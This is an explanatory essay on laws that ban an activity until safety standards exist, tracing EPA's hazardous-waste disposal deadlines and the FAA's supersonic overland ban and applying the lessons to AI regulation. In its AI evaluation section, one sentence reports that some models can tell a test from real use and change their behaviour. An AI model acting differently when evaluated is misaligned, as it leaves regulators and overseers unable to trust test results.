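# Laws that ban an activity until safety standards are written, and what they mean for AI

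## What it means to ban something until a standard exists

In September 2026 California banned the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, an AI program that converses like a human and can keep up a relationship with its user (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban runs until January 1, 2031, to give lawmakers time to update the rules for such toys, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author.

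A gate is a rule that forbids a step, such as selling a product, until the product meets some condition. Its pass criteria are the measurable conditions the product must meet, such as a maximum dose or a test score. A placeholder ban is a gate that takes effect before anyone has written its pass criteria. When the ban starts, even a company willing to pay any compliance cost has no standard to meet, so it can wait or try to help write one. California's toy ban fits this definition loosely, since it doesn't require anyone to write criteria.

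An ordinary licence also starts from a ban. Under the US Clean Water Act, nobody may discharge dredged or fill material into protected waters without a permit, but the tests for getting one are already written. The applicant must show that there is no "practicable alternative" and must take all appropriate and practicable steps to reduce the damage (Karkkainen 2006, *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*). Applicants may dispute how those tests apply to a particular marsh, but they know what they have to prove. A permanent ban, such as California's older prohibition on toys contaminated with toxic substances, has no such tests, and nobody is drafting any.

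Under a duty to take "reasonable care", by contrast, an activity is legal from the first day, and courts decide afterwards whether a company was careful enough. California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, works this way. Businesses must give "clear and reasonable warning" to people they expose to listed carcinogens and reproductive toxins, but the statute does not define the phrase. A business is exempt if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which later regulations defined for carcinogens as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The law also allows a state agency to publish numerical exposure limits that count as safe. Companies had good reason to want those limits, because the vague duty left them open to lawsuits they might lose, and Karkkainen reports that the state set nearly three hundred. In the meantime, companies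 could stay in business and argue about the warnings later, which a placeholder ban does not allow.

### Five choices in the drafting

Two placeholder bans can forbid the same thing and have quite different effects, depending on how the drafters answer five questions:

1. Who writes the pass criteria?
2. By what date?
3. What happens if the date passes and the criteria do not exist?
4. May people who were already doing the thing carry on?
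5. Can anyone gather evidence while the gate is shut?

The criteria may come from an agency, an international body or a private standards organisation. When a company has bound itself by its own policy, it usually writes the criteria itself and can later change them.

Many American statutes set deadlines for agency rules, and agencies often miss them. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites a large study in which agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency was late on 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act. Deadlines do speed rules up, by about 100 days on average. But the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) says a typical rulemaking takes one to two years, and many deadlines allow no more time than that, so a date in a statute is weak evidence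 of when a ban will end.

The consequence of missing the deadline for a standard is therefore important. Drafters can keep the ban in place, lift it, or leave the outcome undefined. Congress chose a more unusual consequence in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration did not issue final labeling rules within 24 months, its own proposed rules would become binding. This is one form of hammer provision, a rule that automatically imposes a result when a deadline is missed. The result is generally harsh, so that both the agency and the industry want the standard finished. If Congress has not specified a consequence, people harmed by the delay can sue, and a court can order the agency to issue a rule. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the court cannot tell the agency what to put in the rule, so everyone must still wait for the criteria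 after a successful lawsuit.

A sunset is a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US policy group, recommends sunsets and periodic review for future AI regulations so that the rules adapt as the technology changes. In a placeholder ban, a sunset also ends the ban on a fixed date even if no one has written the criteria. It can therefore serve as a missed-deadline rule in a law that sets no deadline for writing them.

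How a ban treats existing activity determines who is hurt by the wait for a standard. If the ban applies to everyone, it shuts down existing businesses the day it takes effect. If it exempts existing sellers, it protects them from new competitors until the standard is written, so they may come to favor the delay.

Whoever writes a safety standard needs evidence of what level of exposure or what kind of behavior does harm, and a ban can make that evidence harder to gather. A ban on sale still allows laboratory work and supervised trials, but a ban on manufacture may not. California's toy law covers manufacture and has no exemption for research. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill now before the U.S. Congress, would restrict only deployment, so a developer could keep testing in-house. The bill defines deployment as giving access to an AI system outside the developer's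 custody.

### How the missed-deadline rule changes who wants delay

Suppose a company makes a headband that passes a weak electric current through the scalp to help people sleep. The legislature bans its sale until a health agency sets a limit on the current, and gives the agency two years to do so. If the company could sell the headband without a limit, it would earn $2 million a month. Under the limit the agency is drafting, it would earn $1.5 million, because safer electronics cost more. A maker of sleeping pills loses customers whenever headbands are on sale.

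If the ban stays in place after the two years, each month of delay costs the headband company $1.5 million. The company will hand over its test data, and it may accept a stricter limit than it thinks necessary to get the rule out sooner. The pill maker gains from every month of delay, so it has reason to ask for another study.

Suppose instead that the ban ends when the deadline passes, even if the agency hasn't written a standard. The company earns $2 million a month without a standard and $1.5 million with one, so each month of delay is worth $500,000 to it, and it keeps its test data from the agency. The pill maker also changes sides. Headbands will return to the market either way, so it now favors a limit, which would at least make them more expensive. Consumer groups could wait while the ban was in force, but now they need the agency to finish on time.

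If a ban was supposed to last two years and the law doesn't specify what happens if there is still no standard by then, companies can disagree about whether the ban applies in the third year. A cautious company stays out of the market, while a bolder one sells its product and risks a court ruling that the ban still applies.

Karkkainen uses the term "regulatory penalty default" for a harsh fallback that gives a company a reason to arrange something better. The idea comes from contract theory, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner illustrated it with *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A miller sued a carrier for the profits he lost while a replacement crankshaft was late. The court held that he could not recover them unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances. The rule gives customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to say so beforehand, when they might otherwise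 have kept it to themselves. Regulators face a similar problem, since a company often knows more about its product than they do, or could find out more easily. Banning the product until a standard exists gives the company a reason to investigate and disclose what it finds.

The analogy is imperfect because the miller could protect himself by speaking, while the headband company can supply all the data it has and still be banned until the agency writes the standard.

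In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. They differed in what would happen if no rule was issued, though neither was a ban as defined above. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the statute, and many of them would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued no rules within eighteen months of opening. Lenders sent the bureau large amounts of data, and it adjusted its limits on fees for small loans in response. According to Lipton, no lawsuits followed. Mortgage trade groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

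Congress asked the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that merchants pay on debit-card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to cost, but it set no default cap. If a court struck down the Fed's rule, fees would be effectively unregulated again, so banks could only gain from a challenge. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents, then raised it to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. Lipton suspects it did so because it feared a suit from the banks. A district court threw out the rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

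The incentive Lipton describes is real enough, but two examples from one statute, in an article that argues for strong defaults, cannot show how often it decides the outcome. The debit-card example is also less clear-cut, because the parties that sued in 2011 were merchants who wanted a lower cap, and a later suit from the merchants' side overturned the rule. They went to court even though winning could have left them with no cap for a time.

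### Why legislatures leave the standard to others

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by writing the criteria themselves, but they usually delegate, handing the power to make the detailed rules to another body. The common explanation is expertise. *Delegation to Nonexperts*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, presents the argument that nobody expects legislators to spend years learning water chemistry and pharmacology before they vote on drinking water and drugs. An agency can also change a number when the science changes, without waiting for a new act.

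Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, treat delegation as a choice between two flawed processes. Congressional committees trade favors and lack information, while agencies have aims of their own. They argue that Congress delegates the subjects its committees handle worst. Detailed legislation does not guarantee independence from industry either. Congress enacted precise tariff rates in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 but left most of the work of developing them to the industries concerned.

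Epstein and O'Halloran discuss critics, including the law professor David Schoenbrod, who take the less flattering view that delegation lets members of Congress avoid responsibility for hard choices and blame an agency instead. Lipton notes that delegation can also postpone a political disagreement. *Delegating for Trust* points out that expertise cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress could invest in its own expertise and often does not. It suggests that legislators also value the procedures agencies must follow, which make decisions more transparent and the reasons for them more credible.

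Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart, and a placeholder ban is compatible with all of them. The legislature stops the activity for now and leaves open what would make it acceptable, which may be what its members disagree about.

After Congress delegates a decision to an agency, the agency can choose a policy different from the one Congress intended, which Epstein and O'Halloran call bureaucratic drift. The policy will survive unless the House, the Senate and the president can agree to overturn it. Legislators therefore limit the powers they delegate. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) recommends one such limit, a strong minimum standard that an agency may raise but not lower, to protect against an agency that does nothing or serves the industry it regulates.

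Private bodies write standards too, largely because the engineers who know a product tend to work for the firms that make it. In the European Union, the Commission asks European standards organisations to write harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a product complies if it follows one. If a law bans an activity until a standard exists, the people writing that standard may therefore work for companies waiting for the ban to end.

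### Evaluations and thresholds in AI

Pass criteria for AI would most likely be based on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or question it about growing a pathogen, and score the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by the UK government, includes such tests among its recommended practices for managing risk, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But the tests can be unreliable. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, says that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

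A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model reaches it, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, promising that if a model reaches the threshold, they will have stated safeguards in place or delay the work until they do. The Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* observes that these promises are not binding and that not every company has made them. Gould and Van Loo favor similar automatic triggers in statutes, which would update a law as conditions change.

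A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Drafters use it to pick out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would take about 116 days to reach that total.

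A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, without testing the model, which is much of its appeal to drafters. But it does not directly measure danger. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold may eventually miss models it was meant to cover. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. In a law of this kind, the compute threshold determines which developers must stop for evaluation, but leaves open which evaluations they must pass and what results they need.

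## Hazardous waste in the United States: a ban whose dates forced the standards

The land disposal restrictions are a series of dated bans on burying untreated hazardous waste. The U.S. Congress enacted them in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which rewrote much of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Congress sorted hazardous wastes into classes and set a date for barring each class from landfills, waste piles, injection wells and surface impoundments (open pits and ponds for liquid waste from factories). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to write treatment standards by the same dates, and waste that met its standard could still go into the ground.

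The treatment standards were the pass criteria. These bans are only partly placeholder bans, because EPA had years of warning and often finished the criteria by the day the ban began. The same act contains a purer placeholder ban that few people discuss. From the day of enactment, it barred anyone from putting bulk liquid hazardous waste in a salt dome, mine or cave until EPA had found the practice safe, written standards for it and issued a permit. Congress gave EPA no deadline for any of these steps.

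### Why Congress did not trust the agency

EPA had already missed one important deadline. The 1976 act gave it 18 months to write the basic hazardous waste rules, but it took so long that it was sued (Hill 1991). It issued the rules in May 1980.

Relations got worse under the Reagan administration. In February 1982 EPA's administrator, Anne Burford, suspended a ban on burying drums of liquid waste, without notice or public comment. Ottinger (1985), in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, reports that thousands of drums went into at least three landfills before pressure from Congress and the public restored the ban 18 days later. EPA also let companies bury liquids as solids if they first mixed them with cat litter, which cost a little over five dollars a drum. Assistant administrator Rita Lavelle believed the federal government had no right to interfere with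 the market by keeping wastes out of landfills. She was dismissed in February 1983, and Burford resigned the next month. Ottinger was then a Democratic member of Congress, so his account is not neutral, but the dates are a matter of record.

Meanwhile, at least 80% of regulated hazardous waste was going into impoundments, landfills or deep wells. A 1983 EPA study found that over 70% of the impoundments receiving hazardous waste had no lining underneath.

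Mugdan and Adler, two EPA lawyers writing in a private capacity, concluded in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* that Congress no longer trusted EPA to fill in the details of a statute and had decided to act as its own regulatory agency. The amendments even describe an acceptable lower liner for a landfill, three feet of compacted clay of a stated permeability. Many provisions took effect without any EPA rule. The hammers were an intrusion by Congress into the agency's work, and Senator Steve Symms of Idaho attacked them as such.

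### The timetable

Congress dealt first with the wastes it considered most dangerous, starting with solvents and dioxins and then the "California list", named after that state's earlier restrictions. It covers strong acids and liquids containing cyanide, certain metals or PCBs, along with wastes high in halogenated organic compounds. EPA had to rank all the other listed wastes by hazard and volume and deal with them in three batches, known as thirds.

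| Class | Deadline | If EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Full ban | Issued standards on November 7, 1986 |
| California list | July 8, 1987 | Full ban above concentrations written in the act | Issued standards that day for PCBs and some halogenated organics; left Congress's figures in force for metals and cyanide |
| First third | August 8, 1988 | Soft hammer | Set standards for some wastes |
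| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Soft hammer | Set standards for some wastes, including leftovers from the first third |
| Last third, and anything unfinished | May 8, 1990 | Hard hammer | Issued its last scheduled rule in May 1990 |

Deep injection wells had a separate deadline for the solvents, dioxins and California list wastes. If EPA had not decided by August 8, 1988 whether injecting one of these wastes was safe, injecting that waste became illegal.

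Under the soft hammer, if EPA missed the date for a waste in the first two thirds, companies could still put it in a landfill or impoundment on two conditions. The site had to meet the act's requirements for new facilities, which meant double liners, a system for collecting contaminated water, and groundwater monitoring. The company that produced the waste also had to certify that it had looked for treatment capacity and that such disposal was the only practical alternative. In *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988), EPA interpreted these conditions as applying only to landfills and impoundments, so other kinds of land disposal could continue as before.

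The hard hammer of May 1990 banned all land disposal of any scheduled waste that still had no standard. Two other rules made the ban harsher. Congress had prohibited storing banned waste except to accumulate enough for proper treatment or disposal, so a factory could not store its waste until EPA set a standard. And under EPA's existing rules, the ash or sludge left after treating a listed waste counted as the same listed waste, so without a standard, a company could burn its waste and still have no legal place to bury the ash. Both the factories and the firms that treated their waste therefore needed EPA to finish the standards.

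EPA's record is roughly what the theory of hammers would predict. It issued the solvent and dioxin standards, which had a full ban behind them, a day before the deadline. In the first third, where the fallback was soft, it proposed standards for 41 listed wastes and set none for the discarded commercial chemicals on the schedule. But the first third was also much longer than the solvent and dioxin class named in the act, which had only nine waste codes, so EPA might have fallen behind there under any fallback. In June 1989, nearly a year before the hard hammer was due to take effect, EPA issued some of the missing first-third standards (EPA 1989).

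For wastes that EPA listed as hazardous after November 1984, Congress set a six-month deadline. No ban took effect automatically if EPA missed it, so companies could keep burying the waste.

### Safety valves

A full ban could have left factories with waste and nowhere to send it, so Congress provided three ways out.

The broadest exception was a national capacity variance, which let EPA postpone a ban on a particular waste for up to two years if the country did not have enough treatment capacity. A company could also apply for a one-year extension, renewable once, but it had to show that it had a binding contract to build or obtain capacity and that the delay was outside its control. The two could be combined for a delay of up to four years. During that time, any landfill or impoundment taking the waste had to meet the standards for new sites.

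EPA sometimes reconsidered variances. In April 1988 it proposed two-year variances for 16 of the first-third wastes. In May, after receiving the results of a national survey of treatment facilities, it withdrew nine of those proposals and added one. It also moved to cancel variances granted in earlier rules, because the survey had found enough incinerators for liquid waste.

The third way out was a no-migration petition. An applicant had to demonstrate "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous would leave the disposal site for as long as the waste remained hazardous. That could mean forever for a metal, which never breaks down. Of the three, only the petition depended on whether burial was safe, and it put the burden of proof on the company. Outsiders had trouble contesting approvals. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals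 court in Washington, held that it could not review an approval under the act's main judicial review section.

### How EPA arrived at a number

EPA set treatment limits for most wastes based on the "best demonstrated available technology". It grouped wastes that could be treated in similar ways, identified the best treatment already shown to work on each group, and set the limit at the concentration that treatment could achieve. A company could then use any method except dilution to meet the limit. In a few cases EPA required a particular technology instead.

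How EPA measured the result depended on the treatment. Incineration is meant to destroy a chemical, so the limit applied to the total amount left in the residue. Stabilization locks a metal into a solid without removing it, so the laboratory tested how much of the metal leached into a liquid.

In April 1988, for example, EPA proposed high-temperature metals recovery as the best available treatment for the zinc-containing dust from electric steel furnaces. It also proposed a two-year variance because there were too few facilities to handle all the dust. Its August 1988 rule set a treatment standard for the dust, but EPA decided it lacked authority to set one for the slag left over from recovery. The D.C. Circuit held this exemption unlawful in *American Petroleum Inst. v. EPA* (1990).

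The limit for liquid waste containing lead was simpler to set because Congress chose the number itself. From July 8, 1987, nobody could dispose of this waste on land if it contained 500 milligrams of lead or more per liter, which is about 100 grams in a 200-liter drum. Congress told EPA to set a stricter limit if health or the environment required one, but EPA kept the original. EPA also accepted solidifying the waste as a way to avoid the ban, which covered only liquids. Companies that sold more advanced treatment challenged both decisions in court.

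### The fight over the criteria

In January 1986 EPA originally proposed combining the technology-based limits with "screening levels", concentrations below which it saw no need for concern. To avoid "treatment for treatment's sake", EPA would have let a company stop at the screening level even if the best technology could make the waste cleaner.

Ten months later EPA dropped the screening levels and based its standards on technology alone. Eleven members of Congress who had helped negotiate the final text of the 1984 act had objected in writing to the original plan. They argued that the science of risk was too uncertain and that Congress had meant EPA to rely on what technology could do.

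The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced the waste and would have to pay for its treatment, challenged the rule in *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1989). The case is named after the treatment companies' trade group, which was suing over other parts of the same rule. The chemical makers argued that EPA had to find a safe concentration for each solvent and could not require treatment below that level. They produced a chart showing that many of the new limits were well below the ones EPA used for drinking water.

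The court rejected this reading of the statute. Congress had told EPA to set "levels or methods of treatment" so that threats to health and the environment "are minimized", and the judges thought that wording allowed either approach. They also pointed to EPA's own doubts about its screening levels. EPA knew of no safe level of exposure to the solvents that cause cancer, its reference doses could understate the danger to sensitive people, and it had poor data on whether solvents would eat through landfill liners. EPA had to consider treatment costs when it set the drinking water limits, but the section on waste treatment has no such requirement.

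The court still rejected EPA's explanation for the rule. EPA had told the public that the members of Congress were wrong about what the statute required, and then that adopting the rule they preferred was the best response to their comments. The judges called this "fatally flawed" and sent the issue back to EPA for a proper justification. They delayed their order by 90 days so the rule could stay in force while EPA wrote one. Judge Laurence Silberman, who agreed with the result, wanted EPA to explain why Congress would require wastewater poured into the ground to be purer than the drinking water drawn out of it.

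The Treatment Council and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also challenged two EPA rules. One let companies store banned waste for up to a year unless the agency could show they were doing it for an improper reason. The other let factories use their knowledge of the production process to certify that untreated waste met the limits, without necessarily testing each batch. The court upheld both rules and noted that landfill operators still had to check what arrived.

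### Why treatment firms wanted strict limits

The Treatment Council represented more than 65 companies. A lower limit meant that more waste needed treatment, often of a more expensive kind. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Council had argued in an earlier dispute over used oil that it could sue because stricter rules would have expanded its members' market.

The same argument failed when the Council challenged the California list rule. On the day it decided the solvents case, the D.C. Circuit (1989) held that the Council was not a suitable party to bring the challenge, so it did not decide whether the limits were too lax. The judges reasoned that the companies would want more treatment even after the waste was safe. They compared the Council to a defense contractor suing the Pentagon for buying the wrong type of weapon. They also said that stricter rules could harm the environment,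 for example by encouraging illegal dumping.

I don't think this proves the Council was wrong about the limits. Congress had said it wanted advanced treatment to replace burial, and an environmental group with no commercial interest sided with the Council in the solvents case.

Unlike the pill maker in the headband example, which gained from every month without a standard, the treatment firms gained from a finished standard as long as it was strict. The ban therefore created a lobby for finishing the standards.

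### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint was about speed. *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources* (1985), a trade-magazine article, described EPA struggling with many deadlines at once while the country changed how it disposed of most of its 250 million metric tons of hazardous waste a year. EPA published the second half of its first-third proposal on May 17, 1988, and the final rule took effect on August 8, less than twelve weeks later. EPA said it had split the proposal to give companies as much time as possible to comment on the first part.

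Fixed dates also gave companies time to avoid the new requirements. The act required double liners for new areas of existing landfills, starting six months after enactment. Mugdan and Adler warned that operators might spend those months spreading waste over as much land as possible, so that less land would count as new.

EPA never fully answered the charge that it required too much treatment. It conceded in the solvents rule that limits looser than the technology-based ones might also protect health. But it replied that it might deal with low-risk wastes better elsewhere in its program, for example by using risk estimates to decide which wastes counted as hazardous. The judges in the solvents case noted that a company could also ask EPA to take its own waste off the hazardous list, which helps companies that can afford the paperwork. The courts continued to side with EPA on the principle.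 In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit allowed the agency to require treatment to below the levels that had made a waste hazardous.

A company could get more time if treatment capacity was lacking, but the act offered no variance simply because treatment was expensive. Supporters could answer objections to the cost by arguing that burial had been cheap partly because someone else would pay for the cleanup. Ottinger cites an estimate from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that about ten thousand dump sites might need urgent work, at a cost of $100 billion.

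### Why this was an easier case than most

Hammers have worked elsewhere, as with the mortgage rules described earlier. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the food-labeling hammer of 1990 pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened its position against industry and opponents within the executive branch. But that agency wanted to overhaul food labels. A deadline is likely to help less when an agency doesn't want the rule or doesn't know how to write it.

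EPA knew how to write most of these standards. Incinerators and metal-recovery furnaces already existed, and laboratories could measure what came out of them. EPA based its limits on that performance, so it could set them without first deciding how much of each chemical was safe, which might have taken decades. This approach requires a treatment that already works. It also doesn't establish whether the best available treatment is good enough, which is why EPA's abandoned 1986 plan would have kept the screening levels as a goal wherever technology fell short of them.

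## Supersonic flight over land: a ban with no deadline

Since April 27, 1973, the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the ban, now 14 CFR 91.817, under a 1968 law on aircraft noise and sonic booms. The FAA set no deadline for writing a noise limit that could replace the ban, whereas the hazardous waste bans had dates that pushed EPA to finish its standards. The FAA did not propose a limit until 2026.

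An aircraft flying above Mach 1, the speed of sound, sends out shock waves from its nose, wings and tail. On the way down they merge into two sharp jumps in air pressure, which people hear as a crack like thunder. The boom continues as long as the aircraft stays above Mach 1, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles could be heard along its path across the whole country. The FAA tested public reactions in the 1960s and 1970s. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to repeal the ban, says the backlash from people under the flight paths led to the prohibition.

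### Why the FAA limited speed instead of noise

Some companies asked the FAA to cap the boom and let them work out how to stay under the cap. The FAA refused, explaining in the Federal Register that it had "no basis" for choosing an acceptable overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure that a boom causes at ground level. Weather changes how a boom travels, so a flight that nobody noticed one day might startle people the next. Pilots also had no instrument to show their boom's overpressure on the ground, whereas a machmeter would show immediately if they broke a speed limit. The FAA added that the companies asking for a cap had offered no evidence for any particular number, or even that overpressure was a good measure of annoyance.

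The rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) pointed out. But the FAA rejected calls to extend the ban to test flights. A company could get a special authorization to exceed Mach 1 in a designated test area if it needed to prove an aircraft airworthy, measure its boom or find ways to reduce it. The company had to explain why it couldn't test over the ocean, and it had to keep any measurable boom inside the area.

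The 1973 rule also let a company apply to fly outside the test areas if it had shown that no measurable boom would reach the ground in any foreseeable conditions. This was a pass criterion, though an extremely strict one, so the case only partly fits the definition of a placeholder ban. The rule had no criterion for booms that people could hear but wouldn't mind. The FAA agreed that it should review the restrictions as knowledge improved, but it set no schedule and promised no future standard.

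Later policy brought the ban closer to one that lasts only until a safety standard is written. In its 2008 policy notice *Civil Supersonic Airplane Noise Type Certification Standards and Operating Rules*, the FAA described research into quieter booms as an effort "to make overland flight acceptable". In 2025, the president ordered the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard.

No supersonic airliner was in commercial service in 1973, so the FAA had no existing business to shut down or exempt. That made the ban easy to adopt. It also meant few companies had a financial stake in a finished standard, unlike the waste treatment firms of the 1980s.

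### How the ban held back its own evidence

To set a noise limit, the FAA needed to know how people react to booms of different strengths. The early tests covered only loud booms, because existing aircraft made no other kind. Studying quiet ones would require a new aircraft designed to produce them. A company would have to pay for that aircraft before knowing whether it could ever sell one for use over land, and without the aircraft the FAA would have no data on which to base a limit.

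Suppose a company would have to spend $1 billion on a quiet demonstrator and the accompanying surveys. If the FAA then adopted a limit the company could meet, flights over land would be worth $3 billion to it, but the company puts the chance of such a limit at one in four. The expected return is $750 million, less than the cost, so the company doesn't build the aircraft. Rivals could also design to the new limit without paying for the research, which makes the investment even less attractive. If a limit already existed, the company would face only the ordinary risk of failing to meet it.

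One commenter told the FAA much the same thing before it issued the rule, warning that it would be "unacceptably risky" to pay for designs, prototypes and tests just to start finding out whether the product could operate. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that companies would have to weigh this risk against the possible market, because the alternative was to make the public bear it. The agency also hoped an early ban would stop companies from investing on the assumption that they could eventually fly at supersonic speeds over land, and might encourage them to develop aircraft that cruise close to the speed of sound. It refused to let regular airline routes serve as experimental boom corridors, which would have directly tested how people respond to a daily service.

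The special authorizations did little to fill the gap. The FAA has issued only four since 1973. The first went to Scaled Composites in 2003 for the rocket plane SpaceShipOne, and the others went to Gulfstream in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024, and Hermeus in 2026 for an unmanned aircraft. The FAA (2021) simplified the application procedure but kept the general ban. Paperwork was probably never the main obstacle, since the agency estimates that an application costs a company about $111,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing an aircraft. Toy makers may also complain that California's ban on AI chatbot toys makes it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift it.

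### Two ways around the problem

NASA is now collecting the evidence that companies didn't collect. The shape of its X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. NASA can fly the X-59 without a special authorization because the ban covers only civil aircraft, and NASA doesn't need to sell the plane.

The X-59 first flew in October 2025. It reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*) and had made more than 40 flights by the end of October (AIN, 2026, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*). NASA took ownership of the aircraft in November, but *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as still moving toward acoustic validation, in which researchers check that the boom is as quiet as they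 predicted. NASA must finish that stage before it can fly over towns, survey residents and match their answers to measured noise. The FAA expects the flight testing to take the next few years.

Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, tried to keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground, to avoid the question of what people will tolerate. In early 2025 its XB-1 demonstrator reached Mach 1.18 without a discernible boom at the surface, according to Avi-Go, an aviation news site. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. A shock wave therefore bends upward as it descends from the cold air at cruising altitude toward the warmer air below. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground.

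In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 295 meters per second at cruising altitude and 340 at sea level. In still air, an aircraft can therefore fly at up to roughly Mach 1.15 (340 divided by 295) without its boom reaching sea level. Wind, temperature and terrain height all change this limit, so a pilot needs good weather data for the whole route.

Mach cutoff also gives up much of the speed that makes supersonic travel attractive. New York to Los Angeles is about 2,450 miles. Ignoring climb, descent and wind, an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 covers that in about 4 hours 20 minutes, and an aircraft at Mach 1.15 in about 3 hours 15 minutes. The trip would take less than two hours at Concorde's speed of Mach 2, but Mach cutoff works only at much lower speeds.

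### The attempt to repeal the ban

On June 6, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14304, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. According to Avi-Go, it gave the FAA 180 days, until early December 2025, to repeal the ban. About seven months after that deadline, the agency published only a proposal. The order set no automatic consequence for missing the deadline, so the ban stayed in force.

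The FAA proposal, published on July 2, 2026, would let an operator exceed Mach 1 over land if the sonic boom's overpressure at the surface did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one part in 19,000 of normal air pressure. The operator would have to show the FAA that it could meet this limit, and would have to follow any other conditions the agency imposed. It would not need approval for each flight or route.

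The FAA acknowledged that it still did not know how strong a sonic boom people will tolerate. It took its limit of 0.11 from a NASA study of Mach cutoff and a 1980 study of faint booms from Concordes off New England. The data suggested that at this level only a low rumble and booms too weak to hear were left. Like EPA's waste limits, the number reflects what existing methods can achieve. But it would exclude aircraft that might help show what people will tolerate, since a quiet thump like the X-59's would remain illegal in commercial service if it measured more than 0.11.

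The FAA chose overpressure even though it complained in 1973 that nobody had shown overpressure to be a proper index of annoyance. A pressure jump sounds harsher when it is abrupt than when it builds gradually, even if both reach the same peak. Acousticians have told the FAA that it is using the wrong measure, according to *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026). Two environmental groups, Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, asked the FAA to drop the plan, arguing that it has not shown 0.11 to be acceptable to communities, according to Avi-Go's summary of their comments. The proposal also leaves out focus booms, the louder but brief booms that an aircraft makes as it accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply. Industry feedback was also "largely negative", according to an Aviation Week assessment quoted by Avi-Go.

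The comment period closed on August 17, 2026, and the rule was still pending a week later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the 1973 ban still applies. The House of Representatives passed a bill on supersonic flight in March, and the bill was waiting in the Senate in July (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight*, 2026). The executive order also requires final noise standards, covering both booms and airport noise, by June 6, 2027. The FAA is supposed to base them on test data and consider what communities will accept, but the X-59 surveys may not be finished by that deadline. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, doesn't expect to complete its standard for quiet booms until 2031.

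### How much of the missing industry the ban explains

The ban is a good explanation for the lack of supersonic flights between American cities, but it explains less of why nobody flies supersonic passengers anywhere. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, yet only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft, and they retired it in 2003. Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the rule. The prospect of a ban could still have influenced the airlines, because the FAA had proposed it in April 1970.

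Fuel is a large part of the problem. In a 2019 letter, environmental groups opposed to bringing back supersonic airliners wrote that new designs would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as comparable subsonic aircraft. They also expected the designs to exceed the international carbon dioxide limits for subsonic aircraft by 70 percent (Common Dreams, 2019). These are opponents' forecasts for aircraft that didn't exist yet. But even if the real increase in fuel use were half as large, airlines would need passengers willing to pay much higher fares.

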